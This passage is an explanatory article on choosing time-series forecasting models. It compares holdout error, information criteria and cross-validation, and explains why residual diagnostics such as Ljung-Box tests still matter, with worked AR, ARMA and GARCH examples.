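# Choosing a time-series forecasting model: why the lowest out-of-sample error is not enough without residual diagnostics

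## What is a forecaster choosing between, and what does a residual show?

A time series is a set of observations in order of time, such as monthly sales or the yearly level of a lake. A forecasting model is an equation that predicts later values of a series from past ones. Forecasters usually hold back the last stretch of a series (the holdout), fit several models to the rest, and keep the one that forecasts the holdout with the least error. An older practice, called residual diagnostics, is to examine the residuals, which are what each model failed to explain in the data used for fitting. A model can forecast the holdout well and still leave residuals with an obvious pattern.

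### The candidates

The simplest model with any memory is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

yₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the observation at time t, c is a constant, and φ (phi) is a number between −1 and 1. The last term, εₜ (epsilon), is the innovation, the part of the observation that nobody could have predicted from the past, even with the true model. Today's value is a constant plus a fraction of yesterday's value plus the innovation. The forecast for tomorrow is c + φyₜ, because the best guess at an innovation is zero. Brockwell and Davis (2002) derive in *Introduction* that values h steps apart in an AR(1) have a correlation of φ to the power h. The correlation therefore fades geometrically, so with φ = 0.8 it is 0.8 at one step and 0.64 at two.

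An ARMA(1,1) adds a moving-average term, which carries over part of the previous innovation:

yₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ + θεₜ₋₁

The forecast becomes c + φyₜ + θεₜ, where we use an estimate of the innovation εₜ because it can't be observed. If φ is zero, leaving only the moving-average term, observations two or more steps apart are uncorrelated. The general ARMA(p,q) model uses p past values and q past innovations.

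ARMA models predict the next value. A GARCH model predicts the next variance, that is, how far the next value is likely to stray from its forecast. The GARCH(1,1) is

εₜ = σₜzₜ, where σ²ₜ = ω + αε²ₜ₋₁ + βσ²ₜ₋₁

and zₜ is independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance for today is a constant, plus a share of yesterday's squared innovation, plus a share of yesterday's variance. Take ω = 0.1, α = 0.1 and β = 0.8, and suppose yesterday's variance was 1. If yesterday's innovation was 3, today's variance is 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.8. If it was 0, today's variance is 0.9. An innovation of −3 gives 1.8 as well, since squaring removes the sign: the model forecasts turbulence but not its direction. Engle (1982), in *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation*, introduced the version with past squared innovations only (ARCH), and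 found that the estimated variance of British inflation rose substantially in the 1970s. Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, added the past variances.

Analysts normally combine ARMA and GARCH models rather than choose between them. For example, they might use an AR(1) for the mean and a GARCH(1,1) for the variance of its innovations.

Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous value, which removes a wandering level. An ARIMA model is an ARMA model of the differenced series. Seasonal terms apply the same operations to values a full season apart, for instance by relating this January to last January.

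### Innovation, residual and forecast error

Textbooks and software often use "error" for three different quantities. The innovation is part of the process that generated the data and cannot be observed. A residual is an observation in the data used for fitting minus the fitted model's one-step-ahead prediction of it. A forecast error is an observation not used for fitting minus its forecast.

Fitting an AR(1) model without a constant to the five values 2, 3, 1, −1, −1 shows the difference. The least-squares estimate of φ is the sum of the products of consecutive values (6 + 3 − 1 + 1 = 9) divided by the sum of the squares of the first four values (4 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 15), which is 0.6. Each prediction is 0.6 times the previous value, so the first point has no residual because nothing precedes it. The last column assumes a true φ of 0.5, which an analyst would not know in practice.

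| t | Observation | Prediction | Residual | Innovation, if φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.8 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.6 | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

Now suppose a sixth value, from the holdout, is 0.4. The forecast was 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6, so the forecast error is 1.0. The innovation was 0.9.

The residuals track the innovations but are a little too small overall. Their squares add up to 6.6, against 6.75 for the innovations, because least squares picks the φ that makes the sum of squared residuals as small as possible. The predictions in the table also used later data. The estimate of 0.6 came from all five points, so the "prediction" of the second point depended on the fifth. For this reason Hyndman and Athanasopoulos (2018), in *Residual diagnostics*, say that fitted values are often not true forecasts.

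With a moving-average term, each prediction needs the previous residual, so the residuals are calculated recursively. Software produces them during estimation. For a GARCH model, the forecaster also divides each residual by the standard deviation the model gave for that moment, which yields a standardised residual. For example, a residual of 2 on a day with variance 1.8 becomes about 1.5.

The usual summary of forecast errors is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. It is in the units of the series, and the squaring gives large misses extra weight. In *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos use data up to the end of 2007 to forecast Australian beer production in later quarters. Repeating the figure from the same quarter of the previous year gave an RMSE of 14.3 megalitres, compared with 38.5 for forecasting the historical mean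 and 62.7 for repeating the last value.

Forecast errors are usually larger than residuals for a model with many parameters, since enough parameters can fit any data perfectly. But the size of a holdout error also depends on the period being forecast. According to the University of New Mexico's course slides on forecast accuracy, the same-quarter-last-year method had an RMSE of 16.8 on the beer data to 2007, higher than its 14.3 in the holdout. That method has no parameters to overfit, and the later quarters happened to be easier to predict.

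### Why a correct model leaves nearly white noise

White noise is a series with constant mean and variance and no autocorrelation, meaning no correlation with its own earlier values at any lag. (The lag is the number of steps back.) For an AR(1) without a constant, a line of algebra shows why residuals should resemble it. Put the true equation into the definition of the residual eₜ, writing φ̂ for the estimate of φ:

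eₜ = yₜ − φ̂yₜ₋₁ = εₜ + (φ − φ̂)yₜ₋₁

The residual is the innovation plus some estimation error. For the second point in the table, this error is (0.5 − 0.6) × 2 = −0.2, so the innovation of 2.0 becomes a residual of 1.8. As the series grows longer, the estimate approaches φ and the error shrinks, leaving only the innovations. If the model is wrong, the error persists however long the series is. For example, if the true process also depends on the value two steps back, a fitted AR(1) has no term for that dependence, so it stays in the residuals as autocorrelation.

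The standard picture for spotting this is the autocorrelation plot, which shows the sample autocorrelation at each lag as a spike. At lag k, the sample autocorrelation is

rₖ = Σ(yₜ − ȳ)(yₜ₋ₖ − ȳ) / Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean of the series. For a residual check, the residuals take the place of y. Even pure noise gives spikes that are not exactly zero. For a long series of T independent values they scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√T, so software draws bands at ±1.96/√T, which should contain 95% of them. With 50 observations the bands lie at ±0.28. With 200 they lie at ±0.14, and a plot of forty lags should still have about two spikes outside. A single spike just over the line is weak evidence of anything.

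Brockwell and Davis apply the plot to the level of Lake Huron from 1875 to 1972. They first fit a straight line to the 98 yearly values. The residuals have no trend, but they stay on one side of zero for years at a time, and three of the first forty autocorrelations fall well outside the bands. The first few autocorrelations shrink by a factor of about 0.7 per lag, as they would under an AR(1), so Brockwell and Davis fit one to these residuals and estimate φ at 0.791. The AR(1)'s residuals have a variance of 0.5024. Their autocorrelation is slightly outside the band of ±0.199 at lag 1, where it is 0.216, and inside the band at every other lag up to 40. They also pass all the other noise tests in the chapter. Even so, adding a second autoregressive term lowers the variance by 11%, to 0.4460, and brings every autocorrelation well inside the bands.

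The spike at lag 1 is more significant than the ordinary bands indicate. Cryer and Chan explain in *Model Diagnostics* that residuals from a correct model do not behave exactly like white noise at short lags, because fitting the model has already removed much of the correlation there. For a correct AR(1), the lag-1 residual autocorrelation has a standard deviation of about φ/√T rather than the usual 1/√T. This narrows the Lake Huron band to about ±0.157, which puts 0.216 clearly outside it. The ordinary bands are too wide at short lags, where a wrong model of the mean is most likely to show.

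### Uncorrelated, independent, normal

Residuals can be uncorrelated, independent or normally distributed, and these three properties are easy to confuse. If residuals are uncorrelated, no linear rule based on past residuals helps predict the next one. If they are independent, past residuals don't help predict either the next one's value or its likely size. Normality concerns only the shape of the histogram, which stays the same if the residuals are shuffled in time.

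Repeated coin tosses, scored +1 and −1, are independent but far from normally distributed. GARCH innovations are uncorrelated but not independent, since a large one makes another large one, of either sign, more likely. An autocorrelation plot of such a series can show no sign of this dependence. A lack of correlation guarantees independence only when all the joint distributions are normal.

A statement that residuals "are white noise" can mean different things. *Statistical Models*, a chapter of an online textbook from the National University of Singapore, distinguishes weak white noise (uncorrelated), strong (independent and identically distributed) and Gaussian (strong and normally distributed). The finance text *White Noise and Linear Time Series* uses "white noise" only for the independent kind. Analysts need a separate test for each property: Ljung-Box for autocorrelation, ARCH-LM for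 variance that depends on the recent past, and one such as Shapiro-Wilk for normality.

### Which properties matter, and for what

A forecast normally comes with a prediction interval, a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, so 95% intervals should have 95% coverage. The usual formula for a 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the forecast error. For an AR(1) with φ = 0.6 and an innovation standard deviation of 1, this gives ±1.96 one step ahead and ±2.29 two steps ahead, approaching ±2.45 as the horizon grows.

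The 1.96 assumes that the residuals are normally distributed. The standard deviation is calculated over the whole sample, so it is right for tomorrow only if the variance does not change. In the GARCH example above, the one-step interval should be ±1.86 after the quiet day and ±2.63 after the shock. A model with constant variance would give ±1.96 after both.

Hyndman and Athanasopoulos divide the properties of residuals into essential and useful ones. It is essential that residuals be uncorrelated, because any correlation is information that the forecasts could have used, and that they have a mean of zero, because otherwise the forecasts are biased. This bias is easy to remove by adding the mean of the residuals to every forecast. Constant variance and normality are useful, mainly because they make prediction intervals easier to calculate, but a method whose residuals lack them cannot necessarily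 be improved.

The division suits someone who wants a point forecast, but it suits a risk manager less well, because a risk manager needs to forecast the variance. According to Engle (2001), ARCH and GARCH treat changing variance as something to model instead of a defect to correct. On that view, a pattern left in the size of the residuals means the model has missed something it could have forecast, just as autocorrelation does.

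Even if residual checks are "essential", not every autocorrelation they detect matters. In OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model*, the residuals from a regression for US quarterly consumption fail a Ljung-Box test at the 5% level, with a spike at lag 7. The spike is small and, according to the text, unlikely to affect the forecasts or the intervals noticeably.

Passing the residual checks does not prove that a method is good either. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos warn that several methods can satisfy the essential properties on the same data, and that checking them "is not a good way to select a forecasting method". In their Dow Jones example, which covers 250 trading days to July 1994, forecasting each day's index by the previous day's value left residuals with a mean near zero and no significant autocorrelation, though with a left tail slightly too long for a normal distribution. Yet over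 the next 42 days, a version that added the average daily change had a lower RMSE, 53.7 against 62.0. The autocorrelation plot could not have distinguished the two methods, because their residuals differ only by a constant, which leaves every autocorrelation unchanged.

### The Box-Jenkins cycle

Residual checks became part of forecasting largely through George Box and Gwilym Jenkins, whose 1970 textbook described model building as a cycle. The analyst first transforms or differences the series until its mean and autocorrelations are stable over time, then uses those autocorrelations to identify a plausible ARMA model. Next, the analyst estimates the coefficients and checks whether the residuals are white noise. If they are not, the analyst uses them to choose another model. For example, when a model with one moving-average term leaves correlation in the residuals at lag 2, Cryer and Chan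 advise adding a second moving-average term, not an autoregressive one. The analyst repeats the cycle until the residuals pass, without using a holdout sample or comparing finished models.

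## How reliable is a ranking of candidate models by holdout error?

Box and Jenkins improved one model at a time, but forecasters today more often fit several candidate models and rank them. A ranking by holdout error is noisy. In the example below, with two years of monthly data held back, a slightly worse model has a lower holdout error than the true model about three times in ten.

### Proposing candidates

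Analysts traditionally propose an ARMA model by reading plots of the series' autocorrelations and partial autocorrelations. The partial autocorrelation at lag k is the correlation between values k steps apart after allowing for the values in between, and it equals the last coefficient of an AR(k) model of the series. An AR(p) process has no partial autocorrelation beyond lag p, and a moving-average process of order q has no autocorrelation beyond lag q. If both plots fade gradually, a mixed ARMA model is plausible, but the plots give little indication of its orders.

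Take a series that follows this AR(2), with normal innovations of variance 1:

yₜ = 0.5yₜ₋₁ + 0.2yₜ₋₂ + εₜ

An AR(2) process with coefficients 0.5 and 0.2 has autocorrelations of 0.625, 0.51 and 0.38 at the first three lags, and partial autocorrelations of 0.625, 0.2 and 0. With 100 observations, the usual bands lie at ±0.196. The sample partial autocorrelation at lag 2 will fall inside them about half the time, and an analyst who trusts the plot will then propose an AR(1).

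Automatic searches choose a model's orders without relying on the analyst's judgement. The auto.arima function in R, for instance, uses a test to set how many times to difference the series, fits a few small models, and then varies the orders p and q one step at a time for as long as a criterion called AICc keeps falling. A full search with p and q each running from 0 to 5 would compare 36 models.

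### Information criteria

An information criterion ranks models by their fit to the whole sample, less a charge for each parameter. The three common ones are

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(T − k − 1)

BIC = k ln T − 2 ln L

where k is the number of estimated parameters, T the number of observations, and L the likelihood, which measures how probable the fitted model makes the data. Lower is better.

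In *Comment*, Hansen and Timmermann explain the 2k in AIC using a regression with errors of variance 1. On average, estimating k coefficients instead of using the true ones lowers the sum of squared residuals by k and raises the sum of squared errors on new data by k. Fit to the sample therefore overstates fit to new data by 2k. AICc adds a correction for short series, where AIC tends to select models with too many parameters. With five parameters, the correction is 2.5 for 30 observations and 0.2 for 300.

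For a regression with normal errors, AIC and BIC are equivalent to the mean squared residual multiplied by a penalty for the number of parameters. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, gives the penalty as e^(2k/T) for AIC and T^(k/T) for BIC, where k is the number of parameters and T the number of observations. With 100 observations, an extra parameter must lower the mean squared residual by about 2% to improve AIC and by about 4.5% to improve BIC. In the Lake Huron example, with 98 observations, the second autoregressive term lowered it by 11%, so both criteria choose the AR(2).

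*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that AIC values are comparable only when the likelihoods come from the same data and are calculated the same way. AIC therefore cannot be used to compare an ARIMA model with exponential smoothing, or a model of a differenced series with a model of the original. Holdout error can be used to compare any models that produce forecasts, which explains much of its appeal.

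### Holdouts, rolling origins and folds

Suppose a forecaster has 120 months of data and holds back the last 24. In the simplest scheme, the forecaster fits each model to the first 96 months and forecasts all 24 from there. The errors mix horizons from one month to two years and all depend on conditions at a single starting point.

Rolling-origin evaluation moves the starting point of the forecast forward one month at a time. The forecaster predicts month 97 from the first 96, then adds month 97 to the data, refits the model, and predicts month 98, continuing to the end of the series. This gives 24 one-step forecasts. The fitting window can expand, or it can stay the same length by dropping the oldest month each time. *Forecasting* (2020) also calls this method time-series cross-validation. In a short series, the earliest fits have little data.

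K-fold cross-validation ignores time order. For an autoregression, the forecaster arranges the series in a table where each row holds one observation and the p values before it. The forecaster then shuffles the rows into K groups, often five or ten, and predicts each group from a model fitted to the others. This uses every row for both fitting and scoring. But some models use later data to predict earlier values, such as data from 2005 to predict 1995. Methods that must run through a series in order, such as exponential smoothing, are also hard to apply when the held-out observations leave gaps.

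### How often does the worse model win?

The AR(2) above allows an exact comparison. The best AR(1) for that series has a coefficient of 0.625, the lag-1 autocorrelation. Its one-step error is

uₜ = yₜ − 0.625yₜ₋₁ = εₜ + wₜ, where wₜ = 0.2yₜ₋₂ − 0.125yₜ₋₁

The error of the true AR(2) is εₜ. The AR(1)'s error also includes wₜ, which has a variance of 0.0417 and is independent of εₜ, so the AR(1)'s mean squared error is 1.0417, or 1/(1 − 0.2²). That is 4.2% higher than the AR(2)'s, and the RMSE is 2.1% higher.

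A holdout estimates this gap by averaging the difference in squared errors:

dₜ = uₜ² − εₜ² = 2εₜwₜ + wₜ²

The mean of dₜ is 0.0417. Its variance is 4 × 0.0417 = 0.1667 from the first term plus 2 × 0.0417² = 0.0035 from the second, so the standard deviation is 0.41, about ten times the mean. Most of this spread comes from the product εₜwₜ. In any month, the AR(1)'s mistaken adjustment is as likely to go in the direction of the innovation as against it, and when the two agree, the AR(1) forecast is closer unless the adjustment is too large.

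Averaging over 24 months reduces the standard deviation to 0.084, which is still twice the gap. The AR(1) wins whenever the average falls below zero, about half a standard deviation under its mean. Under a normal distribution, the probability of this is 31%, and it falls only slowly as the holdout gets longer.

| Holdout points | Chance that the AR(1) wins | Expected t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 36% | 0.35 |
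| 24 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 60 | 22% | 0.78 |
| 120 | 13% | 1.11 |
| 375 | 2.5% | 1.96 |

The last column divides the expected gap by its standard error. This ratio reaches 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, at about 375 points, or 31 years of monthly data. Even with that many points, the t-statistic from any one holdout has only about an even chance of passing the threshold. The calculation also ignores a slight autocorrelation in the differences, which would raise the required number of points a little.

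So far both models have had the right coefficients, but in practice the coefficients must be estimated. With T observations for fitting and an innovation variance of 1, each estimated coefficient adds roughly 1/T to the mean squared error. With 50 observations, the AR(2)'s additional coefficient adds about 0.02 to its error, which removes half of its advantage. With 24, the advantage is gone, and the AR(1) forecasts as well as the AR(2), even though the AR(2) is the true model. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, found this effect in simulated ARMA(1,1) series of 50 and 100 observations. Over a sizeable range of coefficients, a fitted AR(1) predicted the next value better than a fitted ARMA(1,1), the correct form. The range was smaller for the longer series.

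Mistakes of this kind do little harm to point forecasts, because they happen when the two models' forecasts are very similar. Holdout error is a much more reliable guide when the forecasts differ. In another of Costantini and Kunst's experiments, the data were series of 100 observations from an AR(2) with coefficients 0 and −0.75. A fitted AR(2) predicted the next value with a mean squared error of 1.02, compared with 2.24 for a fitted ARMA(1,1). Choosing between them by rolling-origin error over half the sample also gave 1.02, so this method hardly ever selected the ARMA(1,1).

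### The best of many

Comparing two models by holdout error does not favour either one in advance. But when there are many candidates, the one with the lowest error is likely to have been lucky as well as good, so its holdout error makes it look more accurate than it is.

Suppose twenty models are each exactly as accurate as a benchmark in the long run, and their average differences from it over the holdout are independent, with the standard deviation of 0.084 found above. On average, the best of the twenty will appear to improve on the benchmark by 0.16, nearly four times the real gap between the AR(2) and the AR(1). The chance that at least one passes a one-sided 5% test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real candidates tend to make similar errors, which weakens the effect but does not reverse it. The winner's RMSE is then too optimistic an estimate of its future error, and the forecaster needs more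 unused data to get a fair estimate.

Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, tests whether the winner really beats the benchmark. The null hypothesis is that no candidate does. The analyst calculates each candidate's average improvement on the benchmark across the holdout and takes the largest. To see how large this figure could be by luck alone, the analyst resamples stretches of the loss differences many times, centres them so that no model has a true advantage, and records the largest average improvement each time. The winner passes the test only if its original improvement exceeds nearly all of these.

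Adding poor models to the list can make it harder for White's test to detect a good one. The calculation treats each poor model as though it might be as good as the benchmark, so one with erratic errors contributes large improvements that are due to chance. Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability divides each improvement by its standard error and discounts models that are clearly worse than the benchmark. Both tests require the full list of models tried, and can't correct for specifications that the analyst tried and deleted.

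### The Diebold-Mariano test

For two forecasts chosen in advance, the standard test is the one that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. Let dₜ be the difference between their losses at time t, for instance the difference in squared errors. The statistic is

DM = d̄ / se(d̄)

where d̄ is the average difference over the holdout and se(d̄) its standard error. If the two forecasts are equally accurate in the long run, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution. The differences may be autocorrelated, so the standard error has to allow for that. The "expected t-statistic" in the table above is the DM statistic for a case where autocorrelation hardly matters.

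Diebold gives the example of two inflation forecasts, one from a survey of professionals with a mean squared error of 1.80 and one from bond prices with 1.92. The survey has the lower error, but one forecast will have the lower error in almost any sample, even if the two are equally accurate on average. The Diebold-Mariano test can compare such forecasts because it makes no assumption about how they were produced. It assumes only that the mean, variance and autocorrelations of the differences between their losses do not change over time.

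Twenty years later, Diebold objected to how other economists had used the test. To choose between two models, they had fitted both to part of a sample and compared their forecasts for the rest. In Diebold's view, the DM test compares forecasts, not models, and anyone who has the models and all the data can choose between them in better ways. The F-test for nested regressions, the likelihood-ratio test, the Bayesian comparison of marginal likelihoods, AIC and BIC all use the full sample, and each is optimal in some sense. A holdout discards data, which Diebold argues weakens the comparison.

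In the AR(2) example, an analyst who fits the model to all T observations can test whether the second coefficient is zero. Its standard error is about √(0.96/T), so the expected t-statistic is 0.2/√(0.96/T), which reaches 1.96 at 92 observations. The holdout comparison needed 375, about four times as many, even though it used the true coefficients instead of estimates.

AIC has a smaller advantage over a holdout when the series is short. With 120 observations, it would choose the AR(1) about 21% of the time, against 31% for a 24-point holdout. BIC also uses the whole sample, but it would choose the AR(1) 48% of the time because its penalty for an extra parameter is 4.8 instead of AIC's 2, which is too heavy for an effect of this size.

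### Too many parameters, or too few

The choice of penalty also matters in long series. Kilian and Inoue (2003), in *On the Selection of Forecasting Models*, compared information criteria with ranking by simulated out-of-sample error, allowing for the possibility that every candidate is wrong. In a stable environment, a suitable information criterion is consistent, meaning that the probability that it selects the best approximating model approaches one as the sample grows. The probability that holdout ranking selects a model with unnecessary parameters does not fall to zero, and in finite samples those parameters raise the forecast error.

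BIC is consistent in this sense, but AIC is not. AIC adds a useless parameter whenever that parameter raises 2 ln L by more than 2, which happens about 16% of the time however long the series is. Costantini and Kunst explain that holdout ranking behaves like AIC if the holdout is a fixed share of the sample. The ranking becomes consistent if the rolling forecasts instead cover nearly the whole sample as it grows, leaving out only the start, as Ching-Zong Wei proved in 1992. Diebold also cites Wei's result, but argues that BIC is consistent too, takes less work, and is probably more accurate in short samples.

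Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, show what a holdout throws away. Their result is sharpest when the larger model contains the smaller, as an AR(2) contains an AR(1). Take the total reduction in squared error that the larger model achieves over a rolling-origin holdout, and divide it by the error variance. For one-step forecasts with constant error variance, in a large sample this is

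W(full sample) − W(initial sample) + q ln ρ

W is the Wald statistic for the extra coefficients, or the squared t-statistic if there is only one. q is the number of extra coefficients, and ρ is the fraction of the sample used for the first fit.

In the AR(2) example, with 200 observations and half of them held out, W averages about 9.3 on the full sample and 5.2 on the first half. The holdout comparison subtracts the first-half value, which removes more than half of the evidence for the second lag. Adding the last term, the logarithm of 0.5 (−0.7), gives a holdout statistic that averages about 3.5. That term reflects estimation error. Estimating the extra coefficient adds about 1/t to the squared error of the forecast at time t, and these additions sum to 0.7 over the second half of the sample.

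The theorem describes large samples, but Hansen and Timmermann found it accurate in small ones. They simulated six processes with 200 observations each, some with changing variance or autocorrelated errors. The correlation between the holdout statistic and the Wald expression ranged from 0.93 to 0.98. They conclude that out-of-sample tests of this kind test ordinary hypotheses about coefficients, which conventional methods could test with more power.

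### The case for a holdout

The same two economists also defend holdouts. In their comment on Diebold, they argue that overfitting is less likely to distort a holdout comparison than an in-sample one. Adding useless regressors always improves the in-sample fit but usually makes forecasts of new data worse. A large model therefore needs considerable luck to get the lowest holdout error, but hardly any to get the best in-sample fit.

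They measured the difference using predictors that had no effect. In samples of 50 observations, they fitted every regression that uses exactly four predictors from a pool. In sample, a single such model has a 5% chance of improving on the empty model by 9.49, the critical value of the test. The chance that at least one model passed rose above 70% as the pool grew to 25 predictors. Out of sample, the chance of an equally large improvement reached 5% only when the pool held 20 predictors, which gives 4,845 models.

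This protection exists because estimation error handicaps large models, so it does little when the candidates are all about the same size. It also disappears if the analyst compensates large models for estimation error, as some later tests do. Another weakness is that someone must choose where the holdout begins. *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* (Hansen and Timmermann, 2012) reports that an analyst who tries several split points and keeps the most favourable can more than quadruple a 5% rate of false alarms. The paper also notes that no guidance exists on how to choose the split. It is safest to fix the split before looking at any results.

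A better reason to use a holdout is that the process behind the data can change. Information criteria weight the first year of data as heavily as the last. A holdout, as Kunst observes in an earlier paper, emphasises the most recent part of the sample, which may be the best guide to the future if the structure is drifting slowly. Suppose the coefficient on the second lag has fallen from 0.4 to zero over thirty years. The full sample would still provide strong evidence for that lag, but the last few years would not. Kunst also notes a drawback, which is that the decision then depends on few data points.

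Diebold accepts that rolling forecasts can show when and why one model does better, for example if stock returns are predictable in recessions but not in expansions. Tests of such claims should use the data as they stood at the time, because statistical offices later revise most macroeconomic series. Diebold is slightly more positive about holdouts in the abstract of the published version, *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015), than in the working paper. He first wrote that they "may be useful" for learning about past performance, and later that they "remain" useful for certain tasks.

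Kilian and Inoue show that when the candidate models leave out structural change, both information criteria and holdout ranking may select a model that forecasts strictly worse than the best candidate. If an abrupt change happens after the last observation, no split of the data into training and holdout sets can reveal it.

In Costantini and Kunst's simulations of stable ARMA(1,1) series, ranking models by holdout error was hard to beat for forecast accuracy. They held out about half of each series and compared how well the models chosen by several selection rules forecast the next value. With 50 observations, holdout ranking did better than AIC when the true process was an AR(1) or close to it, and AIC did better when the moving-average coefficient was large. AIC did relatively better with 100 observations. Overall, Costantini and Kunst lean towards AIC, partly because it is much quicker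 to compute.

They also tried keeping the AR(1) unless a DM test rejected it at the 5% level. This helped only where the AR(1) was true or nearly so, and elsewhere it often made forecasts worse. Plain holdout ranking already behaves like a test at a level of 15 to 20%, and tightening it to 5% makes the forecaster reject too many useful terms. The standard normal critical values made this worse because they are wrong when one model contains the other. With them, the test favoured the AR(1) even when the moving-average term was large. A forecaster can reasonably pick the model with the lower error even if the difference is not significant, but should not take the result as evidence that the other model is wrong.

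### Cross-validation needs a residual check

K-fold cross-validation scores every observation, so it seems to solve the shortage of holdout points. Forecasters avoided it for years because neighbouring observations are dependent. *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) showed that the standard procedure is valid for purely autoregressive models if the models' errors are uncorrelated.

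The condition is easier to understand with some algebra. Write a held-out observation as μ + u, where μ is what the model would predict with its ideal coefficients and u is the error it would make. The actual prediction, μ̃, uses coefficients estimated from the other rows. The squared error is

(μ + u − μ̃)² = u² + 2u(μ − μ̃) + (μ − μ̃)²

The forecaster wants to measure the first and last terms, which are the model's inherent error and the error added by estimating its coefficients. The middle term must average to zero, which it does if the rows used for fitting carry no information about u. But if the model has missed some structure, u is correlated with the errors just before and after it, and shuffling puts most of those neighbours into the fitting rows. The estimated coefficients have then partly adapted to u before they are tested on it. According to *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*,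 the score then understates the true error.

*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) describes a simulation in which Bergmeir and colleagues compared cross-validation with a holdout. They generated 1,000 series of 200 values from each of three stationary processes: an autoregression with three lags, a moving average with one, and a seasonal autoregression with a 12-period season. Cross-validation estimated the models' forecast error more accurately than the holdout did, as long as the model was correctly specified.

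Cerqueira and colleagues think this comparison favoured cross-validation, because cross-validation averaged several error estimates while the holdout had a single starting point, and because the series were artificial and stationary. In their own study of 62 real series, methods that kept the time order gave the most accurate estimates of error. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* argues in reply that some of the models in that study could not handle trends or shifts in level, and that removing these first may make cross-validation usable again. It recommends K-fold cross-validation for short series, after checking the residuals for autocorrelation, and rolling-origin evaluation for longer ones.

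Whether uncorrelated errors are enough is also disputed. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that they are not, even when past errors don't help predict the next one and the model is exactly right. In an autoregression, today's innovation becomes part of today's value, which is a predictor in tomorrow's row, so leaving out today's row does not remove today's innovation from the fitting data. The middle term above is therefore generally not zero. The bias can differ between candidates and change their order. It vanishes as the series grows, and Lusompa does not estimate its size, so the note is more a reason for care with short series, where K-fold has most to offer, than a refutation.

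One way to reduce the dependence between training and holdout data is to leave a gap between them. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes a scheme that predicts each observation from a model fitted without that observation or its neighbours on either side. This leaves less data for fitting.

The CVar function in R's forecast package cross-validates an autoregressive neural network, a small network whose inputs are past values of the series, and then applies a Ljung-Box test for autocorrelation to the residuals. In the documentation, Caceres and Hyndman tell users to disregard the cross-validated errors if the test is significant, because the model is underfitting. In their example, 114 annual counts of Canadian lynx, the p-value is 0.45, so the errors can be used. The AR(1) in the example above leaves autocorrelation in its residuals, so with enough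 data it would fail this test and its score would be excluded from the ranking.

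## How can the model with the lowest holdout error still have faulty residuals?

Holdout error can rank a model first even when its residuals fail a test for autocorrelation. For example, in the textbook section *Seasonal ARIMA models*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos fitted 14 models to Australia's monthly sales of corticosteroids (drug code H02) from July 1991 to June 2006, then forecast the next 24 months. The RMSEs ranged from 0.0622 to 0.0679. The model with the lowest RMSE was an ARIMA(3,0,1)(0,1,2), where the second bracket gives the seasonal terms. It predicts each month's change from a year earlier, using innovations from 12 and 24 months ago as well as recent ones.

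The textbook compared seven models by AICc, and the same model had the lowest. But when Hyndman and Athanasopoulos fitted it to all 204 months, its residuals failed a Ljung-Box test. The test statistic, a weighted sum of the squared residual autocorrelations over 36 lags, was 51. If the residuals were white noise, it would average about 30 and reach 51 only 1% of the time. None of the 14 models passed every residual test.

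*ARIMA*, a set of course slides from 2025, repeats the exercise with newer software and nine models. The test result is the same, but the former winner comes second, at 0.0621 against 0.0619 for an ARIMA(3,0,1)(1,1,1). A wider search found a model whose residuals pass, and it came fifth. The slides give test results for three of the nine:

| Model | Holdout RMSE | Residual variance | Ljung-Box p-value |
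|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(3,0,1)(0,1,2) | 0.0621 | 0.00428 | 0.010 |
| ARIMA(2,1,0)(0,1,1) | 0.0630 | 0.00439 | 0.003 |
| ARIMA(4,1,1)(2,1,2) | 0.0631 | 0.00405 | 0.106 |

The model fails the test over 36 lags, with a p-value of 0.01, but that result depends on the number of lags. *ARIMA models*, one reader's notes on the textbook, tests the same model over 24 lags and gets a statistic of 23.7 and a p-value of 0.13, which is a pass. More than half of the 36-lag statistic of 51 therefore comes from lags 25 to 36, which measure correlations between residuals more than two years apart.

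Autocorrelation, changing variance and fat tails can all be present in the residuals of a model with a low RMSE, but for different reasons.

### Autocorrelation costs little accuracy

Take again the AR(2) with coefficients 0.5 and 0.2, and the best AR(1) for it, whose one-step error is uₜ = yₜ − 0.625yₜ₋₁. The autocovariance of this error at lag k, as a share of the variance of y, is

(1 + 0.625²)ρₖ − 0.625(ρₖ₋₁ + ρₖ₊₁)

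where ρₖ is the autocorrelation of y at lag k. The values of ρ at lags 1, 2 and 3 are 0.625, 0.5125 and 0.38125. At lag 1 the expression is 0.869 − 0.945 = −0.076, and at lag 2 it is 0.713 − 0.629 = 0.084. Dividing by the variance of the error, which is 1 − 0.625² = 0.609 on the same scale, gives autocorrelations of −0.125 and 0.1375.

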